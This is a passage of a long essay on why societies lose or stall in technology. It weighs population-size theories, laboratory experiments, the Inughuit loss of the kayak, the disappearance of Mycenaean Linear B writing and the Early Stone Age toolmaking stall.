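| 10 fishing and farming societies in Oceania | Tools for getting food from the sea | Yes | None |
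| 40 or 45 farming and herding groups | Food-getting tools | Yes | None |
| 20 hunter-gatherer groups worldwide | Food-getting tools | No | Risk of food shortage |
| The same 20 groups, with more measures | Food-getting tools | No | Risk and mobility |
| 49 hunter-gatherer groups | Food-getting tools | No | Risk of food shortage |
| 85 groups in western North America | All objects and techniques | No | Environmental risk |
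| Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | Types of stone point | No | Global temperature |
| Central California, 950 to 700 years ago | A switch from nets to hooks | No | Costs and returns of fishing |

According to the risk explanation, people make more specialised tools where a failed hunt or harvest would be more dangerous. Specialised tools tend to have more parts, so even small populations in harsh environments should have complex toolkits.

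The Californian study is the closest parallel to Tasmania. While population density was falling, people there gave up net fishing for hooks and lines, even though nets bring in more calories per hour. The change was quick and the hooks were of a new kind, so although it resembles the loss of a difficult skill, it doesn't fit Henrich's model, which predicts a slow decline toward something people already knew. The archaeologists Brian Codding and Terry Jones concluded that net fishing, which needs a team, had become less worthwhile than fishing alone, which would mean that people stopped using nets while they still knew how.

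The six-to-two count overstates the evidence against an effect of population size. Two of the six studies used the same 20 societies, and a sample that small can miss a real effect. If the correlation between population and the number of kinds of tools were as strong among foragers as among the 40 farming and herding groups, a sample of 20 would miss it about a third of the time. The sample of 49 is stronger evidence, because it would miss such a correlation only about 3 percent of the time. In that sample, population correlated with some measures of the toolkit, but the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for risk and mobility.

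Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, argue that risk determines how many complex tools people need, while population limits how many they can invent and keep. If so, a large population in a mild climate might have few tools because it needs few, and population size would be only loosely correlated with the number of tools. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that Henrich's account of loss assumes some skills are already close to the hardest that the group can sustain, since otherwise a fall in population would not destroy any. They conclude that population is untenable as the main cause of cultural complexity but may be one cause among several.

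### Head counts and effective populations

Henrich and colleagues reject the negative results because those studies used census figures instead of effective populations. The two can differ because hunter-gatherers who speak different languages may still exchange techniques.

Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, show how large this error could be. In their simulation, larger groups invent more tools and are less likely to lose any one of them, so an isolated group of N people settles at a number of tools proportional to N². With their chosen values, that number is 0.001 × N², or 40 tools for a group of 200. When they linked this group to another of 400 people, its toolkit grew to about 135 tools, as many as an isolated group of about 367 would have, even though at most about one visitor arrived from the larger group every 500 time steps.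 About 55 of those tools were ones its neighbours lacked, partly because the neighbours had lost some tools after passing them on.

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues reply that most of the studies of foragers obtained their population figures in the same way as the studies of farmers, whose positive results Henrich's supporters accept. They add that foragers in poorer environments have more complex toolkits. Effective population could explain this only if it were larger in poor environments, but hunter-gatherers live more densely in rich ones.

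Their point about the census figures is fair, but the point about density is weaker. Density is a poor measure of how many others people learn from, because people spread thinly over a harsh landscape might travel farther and keep more distant friends than people in a rich valley. Still, the theory is hard to test if every negative result can be attributed to unmeasured contact. Oceania allows a partial check because Kline and Boyd rated how often each island society had contact with others. Four of the five with frequent contact had more tools than their population alone would predict, and four of the five with little contact had fewer. This fits the theory, but chance could easily produce the same pattern in such a small sample.

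Specialisation could also explain the positive results. Vaesen and colleagues note that larger societies tend to have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can practise one difficult craft instead of learning every skill their household needs. Larger populations could therefore have larger toolkits without the process that Henrich describes. Specialisation would even reduce the effective population for each craft, since fewer people would learn it. Neither of the two positive studies controlled for specialisation, so they support a link between population and toolkit size better than they support Henrich's explanation of it.

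### Population and the Upper Paleolithic

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied the theory to the uneven appearance of art, ornaments and new weapons in the Old Stone Age. In Europe these arrived with the Upper Paleolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, which began there about 45,000 years ago. Similar finds elsewhere have very different dates, and in parts of Africa they appear, disappear and return.

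In their model, children first learn a skill from a parent of the same sex. They may then copy another adult, but only if that adult is more skilled. People live in separate groups, and some move between them. The simulations gave results like Henrich's, and more migration had the same effect as a larger population.

Powell and colleagues then used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density of Europe at the start of the Upper Paleolithic. The estimates matched the arrival of the new behaviour in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but in southern, northern and central Asia the two dates were far apart. Density also could not explain why the behaviour largely vanished from sub-Saharan Africa between about 75,000 and 40,000 years ago, because by the same estimates density there never fell below the threshold. If the archaeological record of that period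 is complete enough to trust, people there largely went without these practices for about 35,000 years, and the cause is unknown.

Later evidence also conflicted with the model. Newer genetic estimates put Europe's population at a historic low when the Upper Paleolithic began there, and suggest that Africa's was shrinking when the new behaviour first appeared, 90,000 to 75,000 years ago. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues also cite work on shellfish in South Africa. Heavy gathering by a dense population leaves smaller shells, but the shells stayed the same size while complex behaviour came and went. Population estimates for such early periods are still uncertain, so these findings do not refute the model, but they remove most of the support that Powell and colleagues claimed for it.

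### Continents that the rising seas cut off

The economist Michael Kremer tested a broader version of the idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone in the same region can use the invention. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that before industrialization a population grew to the largest size its technology could feed.

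A simplified form of the model shows what follows. Let L be a region's land area and D its population density, and suppose that density is proportional to the level of technology. The region has LD people, so if each adds to technology at the rate g, density grows in proportion at the rate

(change in D)/D = gLD.

If two regions start at the same population density, their technology and density will therefore diverge, because the larger region has more inventors. The flooding of the land bridges at the end of the last ice age created a rough test of this. By 1500, on Kremer's figures, Europe, Asia and Africa together had almost five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The regions rank in the same order by land area and, broadly, by technology. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and mainland Australia, the people died out some 4,000 years after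 the sea isolated them.

Tasmania's simple toolkit fits the ranking, but its population density may not. Jones's estimate of 4,000 inhabitants gives about 0.06 people per square kilometre, and the newer estimate of 7,000 gives about 0.1, both higher than Kremer's figure for Australia. More recent estimates for Australia are also higher than Kremer's, so the two places may have had similar densities. The regions also differed in much besides size. Europe and Asia had more large animals and cereals suitable for farming, much of Australia is desert, and people reached the Americas tens of thousands of years after they reached Asia. Five regions are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size. The comparison makes it plausible that small, isolated populations advance more slowly, but it cannot show that they lose technology they already have.

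### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary group size and keep everything else the same, but only for a few hours and with simple tasks. Derex and Mesoudi counted five experiments from four research teams in which larger groups did better, and two in which they did not.

In the best-known test, the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a demonstration of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then drew them in a computer game that scored the results. Between the 15 rounds, players could see how a group member of their choice had made a tool. Tools were less likely to get worse in larger groups, which were also more likely to keep making both kinds. But the gains tapered off, and according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, groups of 8 and 16 did about equally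 well.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the right level of analysis depends on the question. A group of 16 is more likely than a pair to include someone who can still make a good net, even if its average member is no better. The whole group's result matters more than the average member's for whether a technique survives in a society, since others can relearn it from the one person who still has it.

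Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues tested learning over ten laboratory generations in *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014). New participants in each generation could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. In an image-editing task, skill improved steadily over the generations only when participants could learn from five people. Another experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when participants could learn from only one person. The knot experiment is the nearest laboratory equivalent to Henrich's account of Tasmania.

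A larger experiment had the opposite result. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to make paper planes. Over eight generations, students saw the planes of one, two or four predecessors, with the same viewing time for each plane. Others worked alone and made eight planes in a row. From the first generation to the last, average flight distance rose by 1.21 metres with one predecessor and by 1.38 metres for those working alone. It rose by 0.22 metres with two predecessors and fell by 0.23 metres with four, but neither change differed reliably from zero.

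The students with four models had better planes to copy, but they copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes were too many to keep in mind. Their students had to look at every plane, good or bad, whereas Derex's and Muthukrishna's participants could choose whose work to study. In a later letter, *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues accept that larger groups may benefit if learners can somehow ignore poor examples. The experiment therefore does not contradict Henrich's model, which assumes that learners can pick out the best person, but it shows that the model's result depends heavily on that assumption.

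### When less contact helps

Powell's model treats contact between groups as a substitute for a larger population. This is reasonable if the danger is that people will forget a technique, but contact can also discourage them from inventing different ones. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with a computer task in which groups of six had 72 attempts to invent a remedy for a virus.

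Players mixed three ingredients at a time. Certain mixtures produced a new ingredient, which opened one of two paths of further discoveries, A or B. After the third discovery on either path, players could advance only by combining it with the third discovery on the other. In some groups, everyone saw all the others' mixtures after every attempt. In the rest, players worked in three pairs, and from the 36th attempt individuals occasionally visited another pair.

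The fully connected groups did better at first. But as soon as one player succeeded, the others copied that player, and the whole group followed the same path. Half of these groups completed path A and a third completed path B, but none completed both. Of the twelve partly connected groups, seven completed both paths, and all seven then combined them.

The advantage depends on the task. Players in this experiment could easily copy a discovery, so an isolated pair forgot nothing. Small groups outside the laboratory would lose skills more often, so Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best. A model in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) gives the same result. Fragmented knowledge is common in real societies. The BaYaka foragers of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, but a study cited in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*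 found nobody who knew them all.

The shape of a network also matters less if people do not choose what to copy. In *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025), participants passed musical creations through networks of different shapes. Networks divided into clusters developed distinct styles, but this effect was much weaker when the experimenters removed either selection or copying.

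### A world of billions

In Henrich's equation, each additional learner raises the limit on how hard a craft a population can sustain by less than the one before. The hardest craft that 4,000 learners can sustain has an α/β of about 8.9. For eight billion, two million times as many people, the limit would be 23.4, less than three times as high. Halving the world's population would lower the limit by only 3 percent, and losing nine-tenths of it would lower it by 10 percent. The toolkits of Oceania also grew far more slowly than the populations that used them.

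In some models, technology keeps growing with population without leveling off. In Ben-Oren and colleagues' equation, the number of tools grows with the square of the population, which for eight billion people would mean tens of quadrillions of tools, a reason not to extend the equation that far. In Kremer's model, more people mean faster invention without limit, because the model assumes that nobody invents the same thing twice, though in reality people often do. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, had 570 students combine virtual tools to make totem poles. In pairs, 45 percent of a player's combinations were new to the group, compared with 34 percent in groups of four. If everyone tried combinations at the same rate, doubling the number of players would have produced about 50 percent more new ones.

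The same experiment suggests how a society could stall without losing people. Some students worked in chains of four, with each student starting from the recipes that earlier members had discovered. The second student in a chain spent about 20 percent of the session rebuilding inherited tools, and the fourth spent 35 percent. If this share kept rising, learners would eventually spend all their time catching up.

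The world population of eight billion is also a misleading figure, because nobody learns every craft. If only 800 people in the world practise a specialty, its effective population is the same as Henrich's estimate for Tasmanian crafts. These specialists can practise full time and consult written instructions, which should make copying more accurate, but the size of the world's population does little to protect their knowledge.

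Contact probably matters more than population size in a world this large. If eight billion people split into a thousand equal regions that no longer learned from one another, the limit in each region would fall by 30 percent under Henrich's equation, even if nobody died. Losing nine-tenths of the population while the survivors stayed in touch would lower the limit by about 10 percent. The comparison is only illustrative, since nobody has measured α or β for modern skills. Each region's eight million people could still sustain far harder crafts than Tasmania's population could.

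Today, contact between populations protects against local losses of technology, an effect Ben-Oren and colleagues call "cultural rescue". It works only if different populations do not lose a technique at the same time, and Ben-Oren and colleagues warn that closely connected populations may share the conditions that make people abandon it. More contact would also add little where people already share most of what they know, and Derex and Boyd's results suggest it could leave them with fewer different approaches to combine.

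## Skills known to few people: Inuit kayaks and Mycenaean writing

A craft that only a few people practise can disappear within a lifetime, even in a society that copies its skills well, if those people die or lose their reason to work before they train anyone else. In Henrich's model, imperfect copying degrades a skill over many generations, but a craft lost with its specialists can produce work as good as ever until it ends. Researchers have attributed two losses to this dependence on a few specialists. The Inughuit of north-west Greenland lost the kayak, people in Greece stopped writing for some four centuries after about 1200 BC, and both crafts later came back from abroad.

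### An epidemic that came too late

The Inughuit, also called the Polar Inuit, live beside the North Water, a part of northern Baffin Bay where the sea stays partly open in winter. Their ancestors arrived from the west between about 1250 and 1450 with dog sledges, kayaks and umiaks, the large skin boats they used for whaling. Ice and glaciers separate their territory from the rest of Greenland. *The Polar Eskimo Population, Thule District, North Greenland* (Gilberg 1976) cites the archaeologist Erik Holtved's view that contact with West Greenland faded out about 1600.

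Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, present the Inughuit as the best-documented case of a small, isolated group losing useful technology. In their account, an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they had no one to teach them and no finished tools to copy. For about forty years they had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch Arctic char. They could not hunt caribou, and could hunt seals for only part of the year. About 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Inughuit adopted them immediately.

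If the epidemic explains the loss of kayaks, it must have happened earlier than the date given for it, because the Inughuit already lacked kayaks in 1818. In *A Voyage of Discovery to the Arctic Regions*, John Ross (1819) described the first recorded meeting between Europeans and Inughuit, in August 1818, and wrote that they had "no knowledge of canoes". Some were very reluctant to step into a ship's boat and were terrified when the sailors rocked it. They had no names for any fish and seemed not to know that people ate them, so they had probably lost leisters (fish spears) too. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, also conclude that the Inughuit had lost kayaks, leisters and bows before Europeans reached them.

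Ross's evidence is limited because he saw no more than about eighteen people at once, who had come from a larger group farther north, and his West Greenlandic interpreter struggled with their dialect. Some northern families may still have had kayaks, and an epidemic could then have ended their use in the 1820s. But the Inughuit travelled long distances by sledge, so those Ross met would hardly have been that frightened of a small boat if their relatives hunted from kayaks.

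A kayak that the explorer Lauge Koch found in 1921 at Morris Bay, north of the Inughuit settlements, helps set the earliest likely date for the Inughuit's loss of kayaks. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, radiocarbon-dated pieces of caribou antler from it and found them surprisingly recent. They infer that people in the region built kayaks in a local style until shortly before the colonial period. The Inughuit therefore probably lost the kayak in the eighteenth century or somewhat earlier. They were without it for at least 44 years, and perhaps for more than a century.

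### Disease, driftwood and forgetting

An earlier epidemic could still have been the cause. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, date the loss to "some generations back" and think it probably followed a massive epidemic. The group was vulnerable to later outbreaks, one of which killed about 11 percent of the population in 1895–96. But the Inughuit had no known contact with Europeans before 1818, so any new disease would have had to reach them through other Inuit or an unrecorded visit.

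*Life around the North Water ecosystem* (2018) describes a more gradual loss. The Inughuit gave up whaling early in the Little Ice Age, the cold period that began in the fourteenth century. Later, after a period of isolation and falling population, they stopped building kayaks and other equipment that needed wood. Ross had also blamed the lack of wood, along with the short season of open water. The Inughuit who visited his ship took every scrap of wood they could find, and they made whip handles by tying stems of heath together. A kayak builder cannot train an apprentice without wood, so a shortage that lasted a generation could have destroyed the knowledge of how to build kayaks.

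The migrants' success in building kayaks in the 1860s does not refute this, because by then the Inughuit could get wood from visiting ships. A lack of wood is a weaker explanation for the loss of leisters and bows, which need much less of it, and Inuit elsewhere made bows partly from horn and antler. Snow houses need no wood. Boyd and colleagues report that Inughuit snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that other Inuit used to keep heat in, and one of the migrants later claimed to have taught the Inughuit to build them. This looks like lost knowledge, but the Inughuit may have had little use for such tunnels. Holtved (1967), in *Contributions to Polar Eskimo Ethnography*, describes their older winter houses as stone and turf buildings that already had a deep entrance passage.

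It is also unclear how much the Inughuit had forgotten. According to Boyd and colleagues, they remembered kayaks, leisters and bows but could not make them. If so, their failure to rebuild them would show that knowing a tool exists is not enough to make it. Other sources suggest that they had forgotten the tools altogether. Ross reported that they had no knowledge of canoes, and Holtved wrote that the kayak, bow and trout spear returned "after having been forgotten". In 1903 a surviving migrant told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that the Inughuit "did not know the implement" for spearing salmon. The migrant spoke some forty years after the event and may have exaggerated what the newcomers contributed, but these reports cast doubt on the claim that the Inughuit remembered the tools.

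The population counts are too poor to show whether, as Boyd and colleagues also argue, the population shrank without the tools and grew once they returned. Nobody knows how many Inughuit there were in 1818. The American explorer Elisha Kent Kane listed about 140 people in the 1850s, and Isaac Hayes counted about 100 in the early 1860s. In 1873, a decade after kayaks returned, another visitor estimated 112. A count in 1892 found 243. There was no known immigration, so the population would have had to grow about 4 percent a year to rise from 112 to 243 in nineteen years, and Gilberg concludes that the earlier counts probably missed people.

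There is better evidence that life without the tools was hard. According to Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10*, the Inughuit spent the summer confined to land, eating food they had stored in spring. Holtved met a woman born about 1851 who remembered that dogs often starved and people were frequently destitute in her youth. She also remembered the migrants arriving with kayaks on their sledges.

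### Canoe-makers who died out

Boyd and colleagues mention other losses on Pacific islands. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers collected such cases in *The Disappearance of Useful Arts* (1912), partly to challenge the assumption that people never give up something as useful as a canoe.

Rivers's best example was the Torres Islands, in the north of what is now Vanuatu. The islanders once had canoes, but by his time they used clumsy bamboo rafts that were poor for fishing or travelling between islands. He learned that the canoe-makers had died out. In much of Oceania, Rivers explained, canoe-building was done by a small group of craftsmen, who passed on religious rites along with manual skill. A neighbour who could shape a hull but did not know the rites could not make a canoe that others considered safe. So a craft could disappear while people still wanted its products and could see roughly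 how to make them.

The bow and pottery are weaker evidence for this mechanism. People in parts of Polynesia used bows for sport or to shoot rats, but not to fight. Rivers inferred that they had once fought with bows. If so, they gave up one use of the bow but kept the bow itself. He also noted pottery fragments on Melanesian islands where people no longer made pots. Archaeologists have since found that people in Tonga and Samoa made pottery some 2,800 years ago and later stopped. They could cook in earth ovens and use wooden bowls and coconut shells, so they may no longer have needed pots.

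### The arithmetic of specialization

If k people can practise a craft and an epidemic kills each of them independently with probability q, the craft disappears with probability qᵏ. When half the population dies, the chance of losing a craft is 25 percent with two practitioners, 3 percent with five, and 0.1 percent with ten. A society with a hundred crafts of five practitioners each would lose about three of them on average. The real risk is higher, because masters and apprentices often live together and catch the same diseases.

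An epidemic is a less convincing explanation for the loss of the kayak if most men could build one. By the proportions Henrich used for Tasmania, Kane's 140 Inughuit would have included about 28 men of an age to learn. Even an epidemic that killed four people in five would have had only about a 1 in 500 chance of killing all 28. An epidemic could easily have ended kayak-building only if just a few old men still knew how, perhaps because a shortage of wood had already stopped younger men from learning.

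Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, model societies in which such dependence is normal. They divide a population into guilds, each with its own tools, which no other guild knows how to make. As in Ben-Oren's model of contact between groups, larger guilds invent more tools and are less likely to lose any one of them. On average one invention in ten catches on, and a guild is more likely to lose a tool if it already has many to remember. With their chosen values, a guild of n people settles at the number of tools T for which

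T × 1.001ᵀ = n²/20.

In small guilds the factor 1.001ᵀ is close to 1, and the number of tools grows almost in proportion to the square of membership. Ten people keep about 5 tools, and a hundred keep about 350. In large guilds the limits of memory slow this growth, so a thousand people who all learn the same things keep only about 2,850. If they instead form ten guilds of a hundred, they keep about 3,540 tools in total, because nobody has to learn more than a tenth of them. Ten guilds keep more tools than one in any population above 813.

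Specialization lets a society know more, but the society also loses a larger share of that knowledge when many people die. When Ben-Oren and colleagues cut both populations from 1,000 to 200, the undivided population kept about 850 tools, or 30 percent. The ten guilds, now with 20 members each, kept about 170 in total, or 5 percent.

These percentages depend on invented values, and the model leaves out responses that would soften the loss, such as survivors moving into a guild that needs them. It also leaves out the danger that a real disaster might kill everyone in one guild and spare another, because every simulated guild keeps the same share of its members. The pattern of specialization does match observations from some 900 societies, where larger populations left more of eight crafts, including metalworking and boatbuilding, to a small minority of specialists.

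Ben-Oren and colleagues suggest that specialization may have contributed to the end of the Norse settlements in Greenland. The few thousand farmers there disappeared in the fifteenth century after losing touch with other Norse populations. Inuit society had fewer specialized occupations, which may have helped it survive in small groups. The Inughuit case is consistent with this, since they lost important tools and still survived.

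### Writing for the palace

Greece in the thirteenth century BC had far more specialists than any Inuit group. Kings ruled from palaces such as Mycenae, Pylos and Thebes, and their officials kept accounts in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. It had nearly 90 signs for syllables and more than a hundred for goods such as wheat, wine and chariots. The architect Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

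Archaeologists have found some 6,000 Mycenaean tablets and fragments, most of them at Pylos and at Knossos on Crete. Officials used them to record flocks, wool, land, bronze, workers' rations and offerings to gods. No known tablet contains a letter, a law or a poem. The writers used unbaked clay and probably kept most records for no more than a year, so the tablets survive only because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them. Specialists comparing handwriting have identified perhaps a hundred writers at Knossos and around thirty at Pylos, whose kingdom may have had some 50,000 inhabitants.

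Most of the palaces burned around 1200 BC, and historians still dispute how far war, revolt, earthquakes, drought and failing trade contributed. Linear B disappeared with them. The death of its writers probably does not explain the loss. If half the population of Pylos had died at random, the chance that all thirty writers died would have been about one in a billion. People also continued to live at some of the palace sites. At Tiryns, they built a large new hall inside the ruined palace in the twelfth century BC, but archaeologists have found no tablets from the period when it was used.

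The writers had lost their employer, the palace. A palace that collected wool from tens of thousands of sheep needed written accounts, but a village headman could remember who owed what. Once the accounts weren't needed, people had no reason to spend months learning the signs, and the knowledge would have died with the last trained officials. Greece therefore stopped using writing first and then lost it, probably within a lifetime. Ben-Oren and colleagues' model doesn't include this kind of loss, because its guilds shrink only when the population does, whereas a guild with a single customer can fail while all its members are alive.

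### Greece and Cyprus after the palaces

Much else declined in Greece over the next two centuries. People stopped building palaces and great stone-vaulted tombs, painting palace walls, and engraving seals in hard stone. In 1971 the archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass counted about 320 inhabited sites for the thirteenth century BC, 130 for the twelfth and 40 for the eleventh. If population fell in proportion, it dropped by almost 90 percent. The real loss was probably smaller, because eleventh-century pottery is harder to recognize and people may have gathered in fewer places. More recent estimates put the fall at roughly 40 to 60 percent.

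Trade also shrank, but Sarah Murray's *The Collapse of the Mycenaean Economy* (2017) argues that the number of imported objects fell roughly in line with the population, so trade per person may not have fallen much. Some communities remained rich. At Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, people put up a building almost 50 metres long around 950 BC and buried their dead with gold and goods from the Near East. Greek smiths also learned to make iron tools and weapons in these centuries, so some crafts improved while others disappeared, as in Tasmania.

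By the early eighth century BC, and possibly sooner, Greeks were writing again, using an alphabet adapted from that of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the coast of what is now Lebanon. The Phoenician alphabet had 22 letters, all consonants, and the Greeks turned several that they did not need into vowels. The Greek alphabet had fewer than thirty signs, so people could learn to write without an official's training. Some of the earliest inscriptions in it are owners' names and lines of verse scratched on cups. Because many kinds of people now wrote, for many purposes, the fall of one institution could not easily end writing again.

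Cyprus never had to relearn writing from scratch. Cypriots began using a script now called Cypro-Minoan in the sixteenth century BC and later replaced it with a related syllabic script. A bronze spit from a tomb near Paphos, made around 1000 BC, bears the Greek name Opheltas in this later script, which Cypriots used until the third century BC. Cypro-Minoan, still undeciphered, appears on pots, metal objects and small clay balls in many towns. It may have lasted because its users evidently did not depend on one palace.

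The comparison does not isolate that cause, because Cyprus also had a milder crisis than Greece. Several of its towns survived, and it continued to export copper. Cypriots may have kept writing because their merchants and workshops still had business to record.

### Whether the crafts would have returned without outsiders

People have seldom invented writing without knowing of an existing script. Historians are fairly sure it happened in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and it may have happened in Egypt. In Mesopotamia, writing appeared more than five thousand years after farming began in the region. Inventing a script is far easier for someone who knows writing exists. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, had seen English writing and completed a script for Cherokee by about 1821, after roughly twelve years of work. Greece went without writing for four centuries,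 but it could have gone without it for several thousand years if it had been the only society on Earth.

Yet on the usual dating, Greeks were in contact with people who could write for a century or more before they learned to write themselves. A tomb at Knossos from around 900 BC contained a bronze bowl with a Phoenician inscription, and the people of Lefkandi imported goods from the Near East even earlier. Greeks probably had little use for writing until their communities and trade had grown. That growth might eventually have led them to invent a script of their own, though there is no evidence of how long that would have taken.

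The Inughuit had a possible teacher before the migrants came. Hans Hendrik, a West Greenlander whom Kane had hired partly for his skill with a kayak, left Kane's expedition in 1855 and lived among the Inughuit for several years. Hayes still found them without kayaks in 1861. One skilled man may have been too few to re-establish the craft, or wood may still have been too scarce.

The craft returned when whole families settled. About sixteen migrants, nine of them female, arrived around 1862 and married into the Inughuit. A century later, about 38 percent of the Inughuit could trace some ancestry to them. Their arrival owed much to chance. According to *Living in an oasis* (2018), their leader, Qillarsuaq, had killed a man on Baffin Island in the early 1840s, killed again after moving away, and fled north. In 1853 he met a British ship searching for the lost explorer John Franklin. The ship's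 Greenlandic interpreter probably told him about the Inughuit, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

Without such visitors, the Inughuit might have waited much longer. Forty-four years is too short to show that they could never have reinvented the kayak, but an earlier people lived beside the same water for centuries without one. Hastrup and colleagues note that the Late Dorset people, whom Inuit stories call the Tunit, had no bows or seagoing boats throughout their time in the area, from about 650 to 1300 AD, although they were excellent walrus hunters.

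## Early Stone Age toolmaking that barely changed for a million years

Long before the Late Dorset people, other toolmakers barely changed how they worked stone for more than a million years, the longest stall archaeologists know of. Most of these toolmakers belonged to other species, so their example may not show what people can do. But *Homo sapiens* also spent most of its existence without farming or metal, and for much of that time people probably had minds like ours.

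### Flakes and handaxes

The Oldowan, named after Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, is the older of the two main traditions. Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, struck one stone, the core, with another to break off sharp flakes. They used the flakes to butcher animals and probably to cut up plants. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known Oldowan site, Nyayanga in Kenya, to about 2.9 million years ago. Stone tools from Lomekwi, also in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old.

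The Acheulean toolmaking tradition began in Africa by about 1.75 million years ago, probably with *Homo erectus*. Its characteristic tool is the handaxe, a long stone flaked on both faces to give it a cutting edge. According to *What Is the Acheulean?*, a summary of a 2025 meeting of specialists, the Acheulean was the longest cultural period in human history and lasted in western Europe and South Asia until 350,000 to 200,000 years ago. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) estimate in *The acheulean handaxe* that it lasted roughly 100,000 generations.

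Unlike most early Oldowan sites, which record a single moment, Namorotukunan in northern Kenya has tools from three periods. Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025), in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*, describe 1,290 stone artefacts from layers they date to about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years ago. Over that time, the area changed from a wet floodplain to dry, open country with frequent wildfires, and yearly rainfall fell from as much as 855 millimetres to under 300. Toolmakers in all three periods made the same kinds of simple flakes and chose fine-grained chalcedony, which breaks predictably, from nearby river gravels.

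The site may record less than the 300,000 years of continuity that these dates imply. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) note that the two younger layers have identical date ranges, and that the two metres of sediment between them could have built up quickly. In that case the span might be closer to 150,000 years.

Key and colleagues also looked for signs that hominins had ever lost the craft. Among 91 dated Oldowan sites in Africa, the four clearest gaps last between about 90,000 and 180,000 years. None is exceptionally long given the spacing of the other sites' dates, so they infer that toolmaking continued without a break from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. But the test can detect only very long interruptions, and would miss one in which every group in Africa stopped making tools for 5,000 years.

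A better measure of the stall is how complicated toolmaking became. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps involved in making stone tools. They compared these counts with a baseline for what toolmakers can achieve without building on earlier generations' knowledge, drawn from tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by random flaking. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges of step counts.

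| Period | Steps in a toolmaking sequence | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping and slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Well above |

The longest sequences thus gained one step in the first 2.7 million years, then eleven more in the last 600,000. For most of the stall, hominins may have had no cumulative culture, at least in stoneworking. If so, their record shows how long technology can take to start accumulating, not how long it can stall once it has started.

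The number of steps does not measure how difficult each one is, and stone tools are an incomplete record because wood and hide rarely survive. Key's list of additions during the Acheulean is still short for a period of more than a million years. It includes regular bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000, controlled fire by 780,000 and wooden spears by 400,000.

Handaxes varied more than the word "stall" suggests. Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago*, compared 64 handaxes from three layers at two neighbouring sites in Ethiopia. At one site, Simbiro, handaxes from the older layer average at least 39 flake scars, while those from the younger layer average 16 and look cruder. The older ones are made of obsidian, a volcanic glass, and the younger ones of coarser rock. At the other site, toolmakers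 already used soft hammers, probably of bone, antler or wood. Archaeologists usually find evidence of such hammers only from less than a million years ago. Méndez-Quintas and colleagues conclude that makers adapted their work to the stone and the task. They could vary their methods within a few generations, but the variations did not build on one another.

### Brains, copying, numbers and usefulness

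Differences in brains explain the timing fairly well. Key reports that the frontal lobes began to take a more modern form only after 1.7 million years ago, and that other features like ours appeared in the Middle Pleistocene (about 774,000 to 129,000 years ago), when toolmaking also became much more complex. When living people make Acheulean tools, they activate brain regions also involved in language and planning movements. But better tools gave hominins richer food, which could have supported larger brains, so better technology may partly have caused brains to grow.

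Archaeologists have proposed both poor copying and accurate copying as explanations for the stall. If hominins copied poorly, each generation had to rediscover its techniques, and any method too hard for one individual to find would disappear. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that the earliest toolmakers did not need to copy techniques at all, which fits the small number of steps in Oldowan toolmaking. In an experiment described in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, modern learners acquired Oldowan skills better with teaching, gestures or speech than by studying the tools alone, but this cannot establish that early hominins taught. Poor copying is a less convincing explanation for handaxes, which take long practice to make.

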